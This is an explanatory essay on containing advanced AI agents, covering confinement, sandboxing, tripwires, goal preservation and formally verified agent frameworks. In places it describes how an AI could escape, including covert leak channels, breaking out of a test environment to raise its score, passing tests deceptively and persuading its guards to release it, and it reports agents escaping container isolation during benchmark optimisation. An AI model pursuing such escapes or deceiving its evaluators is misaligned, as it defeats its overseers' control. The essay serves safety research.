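# Agentic containment of advanced AI: safeguards, incentives, and whether complete containment is possible

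## What containment, agency and control mean

In AI safety, containment means limiting what an AI system can do or affect, whatever its goals. Proposals range from ordinary computer security, such as preventing a program from opening certain files, to schemes for confining a machine far more capable than any person. Researchers disagree about how much of this is possible, partly because they often use "containment" to mean different guarantees.

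Suppose a small charity asks an AI system to plan its annual conference. The system has an email account and a payment card, and must find a venue, speakers and catering for 200 people. It writes to hotels, compares the replies, asks for discounts and pays deposits. This makes it an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on a goal. This definition does not require consciousness. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts an AI as able to set goals if it behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way, much as people say that a corporation wants to maximise shareholder value.

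The charity can protect itself through containment or alignment. To contain the agent, it can cap the card at $5,000 and let the agent write only to approved addresses. The cap holds whether the agent's goals are good, bad or distorted by a misleading email from a hotel. Alternatively, it can look for an aligned agent, one with goals its staff would endorse, which would leave the savings alone even with full access to them. Neither guarantees the other. An agent with terrible goals and a capped card can waste at most $5,000, though it can still send alarming emails to the approved addresses. A well-aligned agent with no cap can misread an invoice and pay it ten times over.

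Much of the theoretical literature concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general domains. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 wording, "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". If such a system controlled the charity's email account, the cap on the card would seem a weaker protection, because a persuasive enough message can get other people to transfer their own money.

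### From leaking programs to AI agents

The technical problem goes back to shared computers, on which one organisation might run another's program on its own private data. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) called the two sides the customer and the service. Computer scientists already knew how to stop a service from reading files that the customer had not opened to it. The confinement problem is the harder one of stopping a service from leaking to its owner the data that the customer had to supply. Such leaks generally leave no sign, unlike poor work, which shows up in the service's output.

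Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read later. Less obviously, the service can encode information in the amount of its bill, because the owner must receive a copy. Restricting the form of the bill cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes more far-reaching measures. A service can also signal by changing how heavily it loads the machine, if another program is watching the machine's performance. Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel, meaning one that was never intended to carry information.

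A program is guaranteed to be confined if it may call no other program. Lampson dismissed this total isolation as "quite impractical" because it rules out even routine requests to the operating system. Under more workable rules, any program that a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too, and the customer must determine what goes out through the bill and the covert channels. The customer determines the bill by working out the charge from a published price list, and the owner can refuse the job, as with a purchase order. Where enforcing the rules is too burdensome, a customer can tolerate some leakage and limit its rate.

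Lampson required only that a confined program be unable to leak information, and he acknowledged that a program that works when free might not work when confined. Later writers on AI often want the confined system to do useful work as well, which is much harder to achieve.

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) extended the problem to AI. It addresses the philosopher David Chalmers's question about "leakproofing" the singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence rapidly outgrows human intelligence, and opens by defining an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem". In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy reprints Lampson's rules and credits him with the original problem. Yampolskiy considers secure, long-term confinement of an AI unlikely, but thinks a good protocol might give researchers a little more time to find something better.

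By then, more terms were in use. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) list boxing, containment and confinement as keywords for their guidelines on sandboxing software, which runs an untrusted program in a closed environment. They cover leaks, as Lampson did, but also cyberattacks from inside the container and social engineering, the manipulation of people outside it.

Containment now covers harmful effects of every kind, whereas Lampson was concerned with data. What is being contained has also changed, from a program with fixed instructions to an agent that chooses its actions. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that when the communicating parties are strategic agents, we can no longer assume that limiting how much information can flow also limits the harm they can do.

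### Bostrom's two families of methods

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the classification that most later writing uses. The book treats the control of an AI as a principal-agent problem, the problem of getting someone who acts on your behalf to act in your interest. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, identifies two such problems, one between a sponsor and the developers and another between the developers and the AI. Observing the AI's behavior is not a reliable enough way to solve the second problem, so Bostrom turns to two families of methods.

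Capability control limits what the system can do:

- **Boxing** restricts its physical and informational contact with the outside world.
- **Incentives** make cooperation the better option for it, for instance through rewards that people control.
- **Stunting** gives it inferior hardware or poorer data.
- **Tripwires** shut it down automatically when a test picks up a warning sign.

Motivation selection, which the EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* defines as influencing what the AI wants to do, has four methods of its own:

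- **Direct specification** programs principles into it, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.
- **Domesticity** teaches it to behave within certain constraints.
- **Indirect normativity** gives it a procedure for selecting better moral rules, in place of the rules themselves.
- **Augmentation** adds AI to something already benign, such as a human brain.

Some methods do not fit neatly into one family. Incentives do not take away any of a system's abilities. If the charity's agent earns a reward for every week it stays within budget, it can still overspend, and the reward only changes which action serves its goal. One commenter on the reading-group guide made roughly this point, describing incentives as a change to the world that leaves the agent's goal and reasoning alone. Domesticity is also hard to classify because it aims to keep a system within limits, as a box does, but does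 so through the system's motives.

Bostrom thought that either family would have to be in place before an AI became superintelligent. After that, according to a summary of the argument published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the AI might have a decisive strategic advantage, and constraining it might no longer be possible. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* instead says that a system that keeps improving itself needs both containment and alignment "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity".

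### Containing a system and being in control

Discussions of AI often treat containment and control as the same thing. Chin and colleagues observe that in most of the literature, "loss of control" means that people can no longer constrain what an AI does. They propose defining control in terms of people's abilities instead. People are in control when they can "set and get goals", meaning that they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

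Each condition excludes some goals. Faster-than-light travel is not a plausible goal, because physics forbids it. Winning the lottery without cheating is physically possible, but nobody can do it reliably. The definition also excludes goals that come about whatever anyone does, so humanity does not control the sunrise.

Chin and colleagues name four requirements for control, which the conference example illustrates. First, the trustees must be able to set goals and revise them, for example by deciding on a smaller event. Second, they need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, so someone must see the bookings, judge them and be able to cancel them. Third, they need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, such as a hotel that closes a month before the date. Chin and colleagues call this "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation.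 Fourth, the parts of the operation, including the agent, must not work against each other.

On this account, the charity could contain its agent perfectly and still lose control. If thousands of other organisations' agents also write to hotels, and the hotels stop reading their email, the conference won't happen even though the charity's agent never exceeded its limits. The paper describes real cases with the same structure, such as courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. In these cases people lose control without any AI taking it, and the systems involved are far below superintelligence.

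The opposite combination is also possible. Chin and colleagues do not require people to control AI systems directly, as long as people can still secure what they care about. On this view, containment is one of several means of control.

The authors leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so two observers can look at the same organisation and disagree about whether it is in control. They accept this, and say that anyone who speaks of control should specify who has it and at what level. The account is therefore better at separating questions than at measuring anything. The separation is useful because evidence that an agent stayed inside its limits does not show that its owners got what they wanted, or that they could have changed their minds.

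### Complete and partial containment, and three kinds of impossibility

Complete containment means guaranteeing that no harmful action gets through and every harmless one is allowed. The second condition matters because the charity could prevent all harm by cancelling the card and closing the email account, but it would then have no conference planner. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly call a superintelligent machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to people and lets it act otherwise.

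Anything weaker is partial containment, a term that means little until someone specifies which part is missing. A spending cap limits the size of a loss. A filter that misses one harmful message in a thousand limits how often losses happen, but not how bad they can be. Lampson's ceiling on a covert channel limits how fast information leaks, but the total leaked keeps growing with time. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, another of Yampolskiy's papers, says partial control is probably insufficient in most cases. That may well be right for a superintelligence, but it seems too strong for a conference planner with a capped card, because the charity can work out the worst financial loss in advance and decide to bear it.

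Something is logically impossible if supposing it leads to a contradiction. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of a program that correctly decides, for every program and every input, whether running it will harm people. Such a program would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved has no general solution. Faster hardware would not change this. On their account, the best possible checker would have a small but positive error rate.

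Physical impossibility comes from the laws of nature. An off-switch on Earth cannot stop a machine on Mars within one second, because a radio signal takes at least three minutes to get there. A faster signal is logically possible, but the laws of physics don't allow signals to travel faster than light.

Practical impossibility is the loosest of the three and probably the most common. Lampson thought the number of channels through which an operating system might leak was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite". Blocking them all would not violate logic or physics, but he doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every one in a system of even moderate complexity. Such judgements can become outdated. Chin and colleagues give the example of sending a person to the moon, which was practically impossible for most of history but quite plausible by the mid-twentieth century.

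Each kind of impossibility has a different remedy. Better engineering can overcome a practical impossibility. A physical one requires a different arrangement, such as putting the off-switch on Mars. The only way to deal with a logical impossibility is to ask for less, either by tolerating some errors or by giving up on a method that covers every possible program.

### What "agentic containment" refers to in 2026

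No single school of thought is called "agentic containment". In its broadest sense, "containment" describes a policy for whole societies. Axios's *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reported that Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was arguing for government licensing of powerful AI. The article noted that the word "containment" had been used earlier in American policy towards the Soviet Union and in nuclear power.

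In 2026, "agentic containment" mostly refers to security engineering, the building of software boundaries around AI agents that already do paid work. For example, *How we contain Claude across products*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, contrasts two ways of limiting the damage an agent can do. One is to supervise what the agent does, for instance by asking a person to approve each step. Users of Anthropic's coding tool approved about 93% of such requests, and gave less attention to each one as the requests piled up. The other is containment, which restricts what the agent is able to do. Training and instructions are not containment in this sense, because they shape only what the model tends to do.

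Engineers have found that limiting what an agent can reach does not fully control what it does. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, separates whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do with that resource. In its example, a gym's booking agent had permission to call the reservation service, but no rule limited whose reservations it could change. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) draws a related distinction between least privilege, which restricts what an agent can access, and "least agency", which restricts what it may decide and specifies who must check the decision first.

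Even a complete set of permissions may not be enough if they apply to each action separately. Lotfi and Karim (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, use "behavioral containment" for the problem that a sequence of individually permissible actions can break the rules of the system as a whole. For example, the conference planner might book three venues for the same night, each with a deposit within its limit and each at a hotel on the approved list. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that containment must also cover the network around an agent, because the agent can act on other agents, some of which may be vulnerable to persuasion or technical attack. It lists monitoring tools, smart firewalls and shared oversight as partial responses, but says none of them is mature enough for confident use in the real world.

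## What containment research is meant to achieve

The charity could have any of four aims in containing its conference planner, and researchers who write about far more capable systems have the same four. It could run the agent for a week against invented hotels to study what it does before giving it a real payment card. It could instead use the agent only to draw up shortlists, which a trustee checks. It might keep the spending cap as a stopgap until it finds an agent it can trust, or keep the cap forever.

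In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) want a container in which researchers can test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people at most mental tasks, before anyone knows its goals. In earlier work on confinement, Yampolskiy looks for ways to get limited use from a system that nobody trusts. In one version, people ask the system a small number of multiple-choice questions, which leaves it little room to manipulate them. Yampolskiy also hopes to give researchers more time, while Microsoft AI wants containment to be permanent.

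These aims need different guarantees. A test container has to hold for the length of the test and give its operators accurate results. A container for a system in use has to let some output through, and people will act on that output. A container meant to give researchers time to solve alignment must last until they succeed, and nobody knows how long that will take. Permanent containment is harder still, because a container with a constant 1% chance of failure each year would more likely than not fail within 70 years.

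### A container for testing

Testing an AGI can be dangerous even if nobody gives it a harmful goal. Babcock and colleagues illustrate this with an AGI whose only goal is a high score in *Super Mario Brothers*. It would explore the game's bugs as readily as running and jumping, because both are part of its world. Human players have found bugs that let them set the score to the largest number the game can store, about 2.1 billion. If the software around the game could register a higher score, the AGI would have a reason to break out of the game and then out of the simulated console. It might end up on an ordinary server, where it could discover the internet and other Mario games with scores to improve.

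Many AGIs would probably share certain instrumental goals, which are goals that help with almost any other goal. An AGI that recognises a test therefore has a reason to pass it, even if it lacks the property the test is meant to detect. It also has a reason to take over the test environment and copy itself elsewhere, so testing whether a system is dangerous may itself be dangerous.

The remedy they propose is a container, an extension of the software under the AGI that keeps certain conditions true whatever the AGI does. They list six conditions, and a set of slides also called *The AGI Containment Problem* has a further one, which comes first here:

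- Only the intended code runs, and only where the developers want it. An AGI that can rewrite itself, or exploit a flaw in its own program, may no longer be the program they inspected.
- There are no unexpected channels in or out. Besides using the internet, an AGI might signal through radio interference, read deleted files or leave information for the next test.
- Logs and debugging tools are accurate. A programmer must see the computation that actually took place, and not whatever the AGI would prefer to show.
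- Tripwires are reliable, so the AGI must be unable to remove them or study them in detail.
- Runs are reproducible, so that developers can replay odd behavior with the same inputs and get the same result.
- Reset is secure. After a test, developers can return the hardware to its original state, which means that the AGI must never be able to rewrite the low-level software built into devices.
- Tests running at the same time, or on the same hardware, cannot communicate with each other.

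Accurate logs and reproducible runs are on the list because a test is worthless if the system can fake the result, though they do little to keep an AGI inside. For the same reason, the paper argues that air-gapping, which means disconnecting the computer from every network, is not enough. Air-gapping removes many channels but does not protect the integrity of the test data or the hardware.

No software available in 2016 met all the requirements, but Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy believed developers could build one that did from existing tools and a few new parts. A year later they were more pessimistic about the tools. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) reported that critical flaws had been discovered in the previous two years in every major sandboxing product they examined. They saw no reason to think any of these products would ever withstand a smarter-than-human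 intelligence, and recommended combining dissimilar ones.

They also thought there was probably plenty of time, since an AGI worth worrying about might be many decades away. Suleyman (2026) recounts in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had set to maximise their score on a benchmark got past the isolation between their containers and attacked outside systems. The Mario story was a thought experiment, but its central worry, that a system might break out of a test to do well on it, was sound.

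### Security and usability

Containers cost money, speed and convenience, so Babcock and colleagues sort them into three levels. The table combines their two papers.

| Level | Cost to developers | Examples | Likely users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Similar to adopting a software library | Firewalls, virtual machines, software sandboxes | Teams that have no AGI yet and want to notice a breakthrough before it escapes |
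| Medium | Noticeable, but within the same order of magnitude | Stopping the AI from building up knowledge of its researchers between runs; outside supervision with regular drills; specialised hardware | Teams that know they may have a human-level AGI |
| Heavy | Severe loss of performance or usefulness | A few yes/no questions with shuffled answers; running the AI on encrypted data; a very inaccessible data centre | Anyone handling a superintelligence |

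Developers are most willing to use light containment, which is unlikely to hold a superintelligence. Heavy containment might hold one, but a team that used it would fall behind its competitors. Most earlier research concentrated on heavy containment. Babcock and colleagues thought this sensible because people easily misjudge the risk, but it left most developers with nothing they would use.

In 2016, some researchers thought that AI research at the time needed only light containment, but that this would probably not be enough for AGIs that had shown they could improve themselves.

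Inconvenience can also weaken a container after a team has adopted it. One worry is that a researcher who runs into a limitation will break a security-critical part to get around it. According to the slides, we should expect all AGI experiments to take place on networked computers, because developers need to get their work done. As a compromise, the slides suggest using routers to restrict where messages to and from the AGI can travel.

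### Containment as a temporary tool

The 2017 guidelines quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote that "intelligence is inherently impossible to control", and the computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who thought confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. They agree that containment "is not a long-term solution for AI safety".

Some researchers see containment as a way to develop AGIs with more robust safety properties. One is value learning, in which the system learns what people value and acts to further it. Another is corrigibility, the system's willingness to be corrected or shut down by the people responsible for it. An AGI with both would not need a container. But experience with software suggests that developers will get these properties wrong on the first attempt, and containment is meant to let them try again.

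Babcock and colleagues acknowledge a conflict in this plan. Keeping information about people away from the AGI could help protect researchers from manipulation, but value learning needs that kind of information. They suggest that some of it might be enough for learning values but too little for manipulating anyone. They have no example of such a subset, and they expect that developers will need other protections to make up the difference. Stricter containment could therefore hold back the alignment research it is supposed to make safe.

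### The Singapore Consensus

Containment is a small part of the technical AI safety agenda set out in *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The paper divides the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they exist. Containment falls in the third area, in a part about powerful systems that may actively undermine attempts to control them. That part also covers corrigibility, methods for letting weaker systems oversee stronger ones, and using AI systems without goals of their own to block an agent's unsafe actions.

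The three-sentence entry on containment gives two reasons for the research. AI systems increasingly act as agents with internet access, which makes risky ones harder to contain. Outsiders may also try to get hold of the models, so containment has to keep intruders out as well as keep the AI in. Babcock and colleagues had mostly pictured a laboratory where researchers could unplug the network cable, although they expected a working prototype to attract spies.

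Song and colleagues also hope for formal verification, mathematical proof that a containment measure meets a precise specification, but say that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the most advanced systems. Their entry does not specify how long containment should last. They do not present containment as the main strategy, and they describe technical measures in general as necessary but not sufficient.

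### Should containment be the main strategy?

Others would prioritize containment. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, wrote on X that "containment has to come first" because "you can't steer something you can't control", according to the news report *Microsoft AI CEO*.

One clear advantage of containment is that it is much easier to check than an AI system's goals. An engineer can check whether a computer has a network connection, but Song and colleagues say that researchers cannot inspect an AI system's goals directly, and still largely don't know what coherent goals, if any, today's most advanced systems have. Containment also lets people put off some of the argument over whose values an AI should follow, although they still have to agree on what counts as harm.

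Supporters of containment also argue that partial containment is worth more than partial alignment. They say an imperfect barrier at least slows a system down and gives people time to react, whereas a superintelligence with almost the right goals might cause a disaster by pursuing them. It is unclear whether this comparison is fair. Some barriers do fail gradually. For example, a spending cap set too high just costs more money. But a system looking for a way out needs to find only one, and some errors in a system's goals are mild, such as excessive caution. Which is better therefore depends on how the barrier is incomplete and how the system's goals are wrong.

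Critics of containment usually object that a superintelligence would persuade people to release it. In an informal role-play, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded the people guarding it to release it, even though they stood to lose money. Others later repeated the result. These few games between people show that guards can fail, but not how often. Supporters answer that a laboratory can rotate its guards, train them to resist persuasion, and give nobody who talks to the system the power to release it. Babcock and colleagues agree that careful screening is feasible, because very few people need to deal with an AGI directly, but they warn that those few could face "extremely clever trickery".

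The more serious objection is probably that few companies will choose heavy containment if it puts them behind their rivals. Supporters respond that governments could require it of everyone, as they require safety measures at nuclear power plants, and that a system which only answered questions could still be extremely useful. It may be, but only if people act on its answers, and each answer they act on gives the system another chance to influence the world.

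Babcock and colleagues disagree with Microsoft AI much less if "first" refers only to the order of work. They also want a container in place before anyone trusts an AGI's goals, but they would later let a well-aligned AGI out, while Microsoft AI would keep containing it.

### Containing a technology

A container also protects people only from the system inside it. If thousands of groups can build similar systems, some will not contain theirs. Suleyman originally used "containment" for this wider problem of a technology spreading.

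In an interview for Roland Berger's *AI and society*, he described containment as a way to "keep control of history's most powerful technology as it rolls out at speed". Containment would combine engineering, ethical values, regulation and international collaboration. He explained his concern in Marketplace's *its imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence expert says* (2023): only 20 organisations could then train really powerful models, but falling computing costs might let 200 million people do so within a decade, and some of them would experiment dangerously. The interviewer noted that he says in his book that containment of new technologies has always failed eventually, with nuclear technology as something of an exception.

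A laboratory can contain an AI system without containing the technology behind it. For example, it might keep its model perfectly isolated but publish instructions for building another. A laboratory can also keep its methods secret but release the system by connecting its model to the internet.

Suleyman has since used "containment" for individual systems as well, and sometimes for both at once. In Microsoft AI's essay on superintelligence, he wrote that containment and alignment would be a job for every company and government, even before considering "the crazy garage tinkerers". He said nobody he had met had a reassuring answer about how to guarantee safety.

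On September 16, 2026, Suleyman argued that treating AI systems as persons with rights would make alignment and containment much harder. He was criticising Anthropic, which trains Claude on a document that leaves open whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally. Anthropic takes the question seriously enough to be cautious. Suleyman replies that there is no evidence of consciousness in today's AI, and that controlling a system that believes it has rights "may well be impossible".

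This point makes sense for alignment, since a system that thinks people are wronging it might resist correction. It is a weaker objection to containment, which has to hold whatever the system believes, even if a grievance might make the system search harder for a way out.

Two days before that essay, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reported that the code bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* added in December that it would also forbid them from pursuing unauthorised objectives or behaving differently when they detect an evaluation. These rules amount to containment only if they are enforced by something the model cannot alter.

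## Safeguards the system cannot change

The sentence "spend no more than $5,000" can be a line in an agent's instructions or a limit that a bank enforces on a card. Only the bank's limit is an immutable safeguard, meaning a protection that the contained system cannot alter, remove or switch off. "Immutable" can suggest more than this, though, so it helps to separate three properties:

- A safeguard is **tamper-proof** if the contained system cannot change it. The charity's agent cannot raise the limit on its card, but the trustees can, by phoning the bank.
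- It is **permanent** if nobody can change it. The trustees might have signed away their right to raise the limit.
- It is **inherited** if it still holds after the system modifies itself or builds a successor. The bank's limit binds whatever program uses the card. A line in the agent's instructions disappears if the agent passes the job to a second agent and leaves the line out.

A permanent safeguard is always tamper-proof, but copies of the agent may not inherit it. For example, a lock on the agent's own computer does not restrict a copy running elsewhere.

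### Written rules

The best-known safety rules for machines are Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the other two. In the stories, manufacturers build the laws into every robot's brain, so a robot cannot delete them.

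Robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction cannot tamper with the laws built into them, but the laws can still change. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a research base uses robots made without the duty to prevent harm to humans, because ordinary robots keep pulling staff away from weak radiation. The laws can also change in effect without being reworded. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), two robots reason their way to a further law that puts humanity as a whole above any individual.

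Whether a written rule is immutable depends on what enforces it. Rules for today's language models are usually instructions or training examples, which do not amount to containment. An agent that can edit the file holding its instructions can change the rules in it, and a successor inherits those rules only if someone copies them across.

A machine can enforce only rules that it can check. It can check a spending limit by comparing two numbers, but to check Asimov's First Law it would have to recognise harm, including harm that would result from doing nothing. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) includes among its open problems the question of which Asimov-style laws people could make precise enough for a machine to check.

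### Goals that the system preserves

Another idea is to give a system a good goal early in its development and rely on the system to keep it. Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent agents would tend to keep their goals. An agent that wants to win at chess expects to win less if its future self wants something else, so it has a reason not to change its goal. Later versions of the system would then inherit the goal without outside enforcement.

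*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gives a mathematical version of this argument, and *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) identifies when it fails. In one of the second paper's examples, a chess-playing agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, but a bug in its text interface lets it replace its goal with one that scores every outcome as 1.

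Whether the agent swaps its goal depends on which goal it uses to evaluate the swap. Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and good chess earns 0.5 a step. Playing on is then worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5. If the agent evaluates the swap by its new goal, which gives 1 a step, the swap is worth 1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10, so it swaps. If it uses its current goal, it counts only the chess reward it would earn after it stopped caring about chess. If that is 0.1 a step, the swap is worth 1, so the agent keeps its current goal.

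Everitt and colleagues prove that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent, when valuing actions, anticipates how modifications will change its later behavior and judges the results by its current goal. An agent that ignores the effect on its later behavior has no reason to avoid a damaging change.

Some common designs do not meet these conditions. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), model-free learners, which learn which actions have led to reward without predicting the future, do not evaluate future scenarios by their current goal. Q-learning, a standard training method, does not predict how a modification would affect later choices. A learned reward function might favour modification. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes simulations in which an agent has an incentive to preserve its reward function but fails to do so.

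The theorem also assumes a perfect optimiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop that assumption and consider an agent whose decisions can each fall short of the best one by a small amount ε. With a discount factor γ, the worst-case loss after t steps of possible self-modification is

min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1−γ) ).

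With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound starts at 0.01, passes 1 at step 45 and reaches the maximum possible loss of 10 at step 67. The bound grows because the agent discounts later losses. At the first step, a loss of 10 at step 67 counts as only about 0.01, so an agent that optimises slightly imperfectly may accept a modification that later leads to the maximum loss. An agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal does much better. If its goal is off by at most 0.01, its loss never exceeds 0.2, because it makes no modification that it judges to be bad according to that goal.

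These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every such agent to do so badly. Their analysis also leaves out any way for people to correct the agent. Still, the result means that near-perfect optimisation is not enough to guarantee that a goal will survive.

An agent that builds a successor also faces a problem in logic. To trust everything the successor concludes, the agent would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of logic cannot prove this in general about itself, so the agent cannot prove it about a successor that reasons in the same system. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle.

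Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful for its current goal. Practical systems use a much weaker test. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code and favour the versions with higher benchmark scores. The paper finds that a version's score does not match its potential for further self-improvement. A coding score also does not show whether an agent's goals have stayed the same.

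Even a perfectly preserved goal is not a tamper-proof safeguard. The chess agent can change its goal but is not motivated to, so this is motivation selection. Preserving a goal also works only if the original goal was good, because an agent has the same reason to preserve a bad one.

### Proving that an outer layer holds

A layer outside the system can avoid these problems. If every action has to pass through software that the agent cannot modify, the layer is tamper-proof. It also applies to any later version of the agent that acts through the same software, though not to a copy that runs elsewhere. Its owners can edit it, so it need not be permanent. But software has bugs, and a capable agent might find them.

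Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, try to rule out such bugs by mathematical proof. They work on the agentic framework, the program that turns a model's output into real effects. When the charity's agent asks to pay a hotel, for example, some program has to read the request and contact the bank. Moon and Varshney prove nothing about the model itself. Their method has five steps:

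1. Define the possible actions. The layer accepts only requests of fixed types, such as reading a file or calling a tool.
2. Assume nothing about which actions the AI will choose. In the proof, the AI is a procedure with an empty body that can return any action of those types at any moment.
3. Write a boundary policy, a condition that every step must meet. It can refer to the requested action, the resulting outside effect, and the state of the system before and after.
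4. Prove that a simplified model of the layer obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
5. Prove that the detailed model of the program matches the simplified one. Each step that the detailed model can take must correspond to a simplified step with the same action, and whenever the simplified step is safe, the detailed one must be safe too.

The theorem is that if steps 4 and 5 succeed, every effect the layer emits obeys the policy, whatever AI chooses the actions. Both models start in matching states, and each step of the detailed model has a matching step in the simplified one, so every detailed run matches a safe simplified run. The proof covers every sequence of actions, so it also holds for a cleverer AI, which can only pick a different sequence.

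To apply the theorem to a running system, Moon and Varshney must also assume that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the layer, a condition they call effect exclusivity. If the agent can reach the network some other way, or exploit a flaw in the operating system, the proof does not apply. They cite a Linux kernel flaw that went undiscovered for nearly a decade, and recommend running a verified layer inside an ordinary sandbox. The proof also leaves out timing and side channels, so it does not rule out the covert channels that worried Lampson in 1973.

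Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework with four types of action. Their policy lets an agent read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take a limited number of steps. They wrote the proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and compiled the result to Python to run it. To their knowledge, this is the first agentic framework verified by deductive proof.

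Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, but Dafny checks each proof regardless of who wrote it. A bigger danger is that a model will write a specification that only describes what the code already does. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property. They ran the pipeline four times, on two workflows, and Dafny accepted every final proof. Checking each path took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

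One result shows that a correct proof can be worthless. In the second workflow, the template for the safety property had no field for the effects that mattered. A model that could see the code left a field empty, so the condition on that field was true because there was nothing to check. For example, "Every recorded tool call is on the approved list" is true of an empty record, even if the agent is calling unapproved tools. The specification still passed Dafny and all three of the pipeline's quality checks.

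The proof is a real but modest advance. A few lines of ordinary code can reject requests for files outside a folder, and the proof adds the assurance that no sequence of requests can get around those lines. The guarantee also depends on keeping the list of permitted actions narrow. If the list includes "run any command", the proof doesn't limit which commands the agent can run. Moon and Varshney still have to show that the method scales to frameworks with dozens of action types.

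### A guaranteed cap and a permitted message

Suppose the charity puts such a layer around its conference planner. The agent can only pay an amount or send a message to an approved address. The policy is that total spending, S, never exceeds $5,000. The layer makes a payment of x dollars only if x is positive and S + x is at most 5,000.

The agent's total spending, S, never exceeds the $5,000 cap, whatever the agent does. S starts at 0, and the layer allows a payment only if it leaves S at $5,000 or less. Rejected payments and messages leave S unchanged. For example, if the agent has spent $4,200, the layer rejects a payment of $900 but allows one of $800.

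The agent then writes to the hotel, which is on the approved list: "The trustees would like the large ballroom. Please invoice us after the event." The hotel accepts, and the charity owes $20,000. The proof is still correct, because S is still $5,000. The harm came from what the message meant to the hotel's staff, but the policy restricts only where messages go.

The charity could also put the message under the policy by replacing free text with a form that requests a quote for a certain date and number of guests, and giving the agent no way to accept one. This would prevent the ballroom problem, but the agent could no longer negotiate a discount or answer an unexpected question. Detecting deception and manipulation also requires interpreting what the AI's words mean, so Moon and Varshney place them outside the scope of their method.

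Even the cap depends on effect exclusivity, because it works only if every payment goes through the layer. If the hotel keeps the card number and charges it again for damage, that payment bypasses the layer, but a limit at the bank would catch it.

### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending proof from one layer of software to much of the physical world. A powerful AI program would have to carry a proof that it meets a safety specification, and computer chips would run no program without one. Secure hardware would also control dangerous equipment, such as DNA synthesis machines and military drones, by checking each action against formal rules before allowing it.

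The scheme relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding a proof may take a superintelligence, but one existing checker for mathematical proofs is about 300 lines of code. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the program and its proof, as long as people control the checker. Those people would need to understand only the checker and the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the resulting limits on software to immutable laws of physics. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes the aim as making harm physically impossible.

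This approach requires much more than Moon and Varshney's, which can be applied to any model as it is. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Their approach also requires makers of powerful hardware everywhere to take part, since an AI could otherwise run on chips from a maker that didn't.

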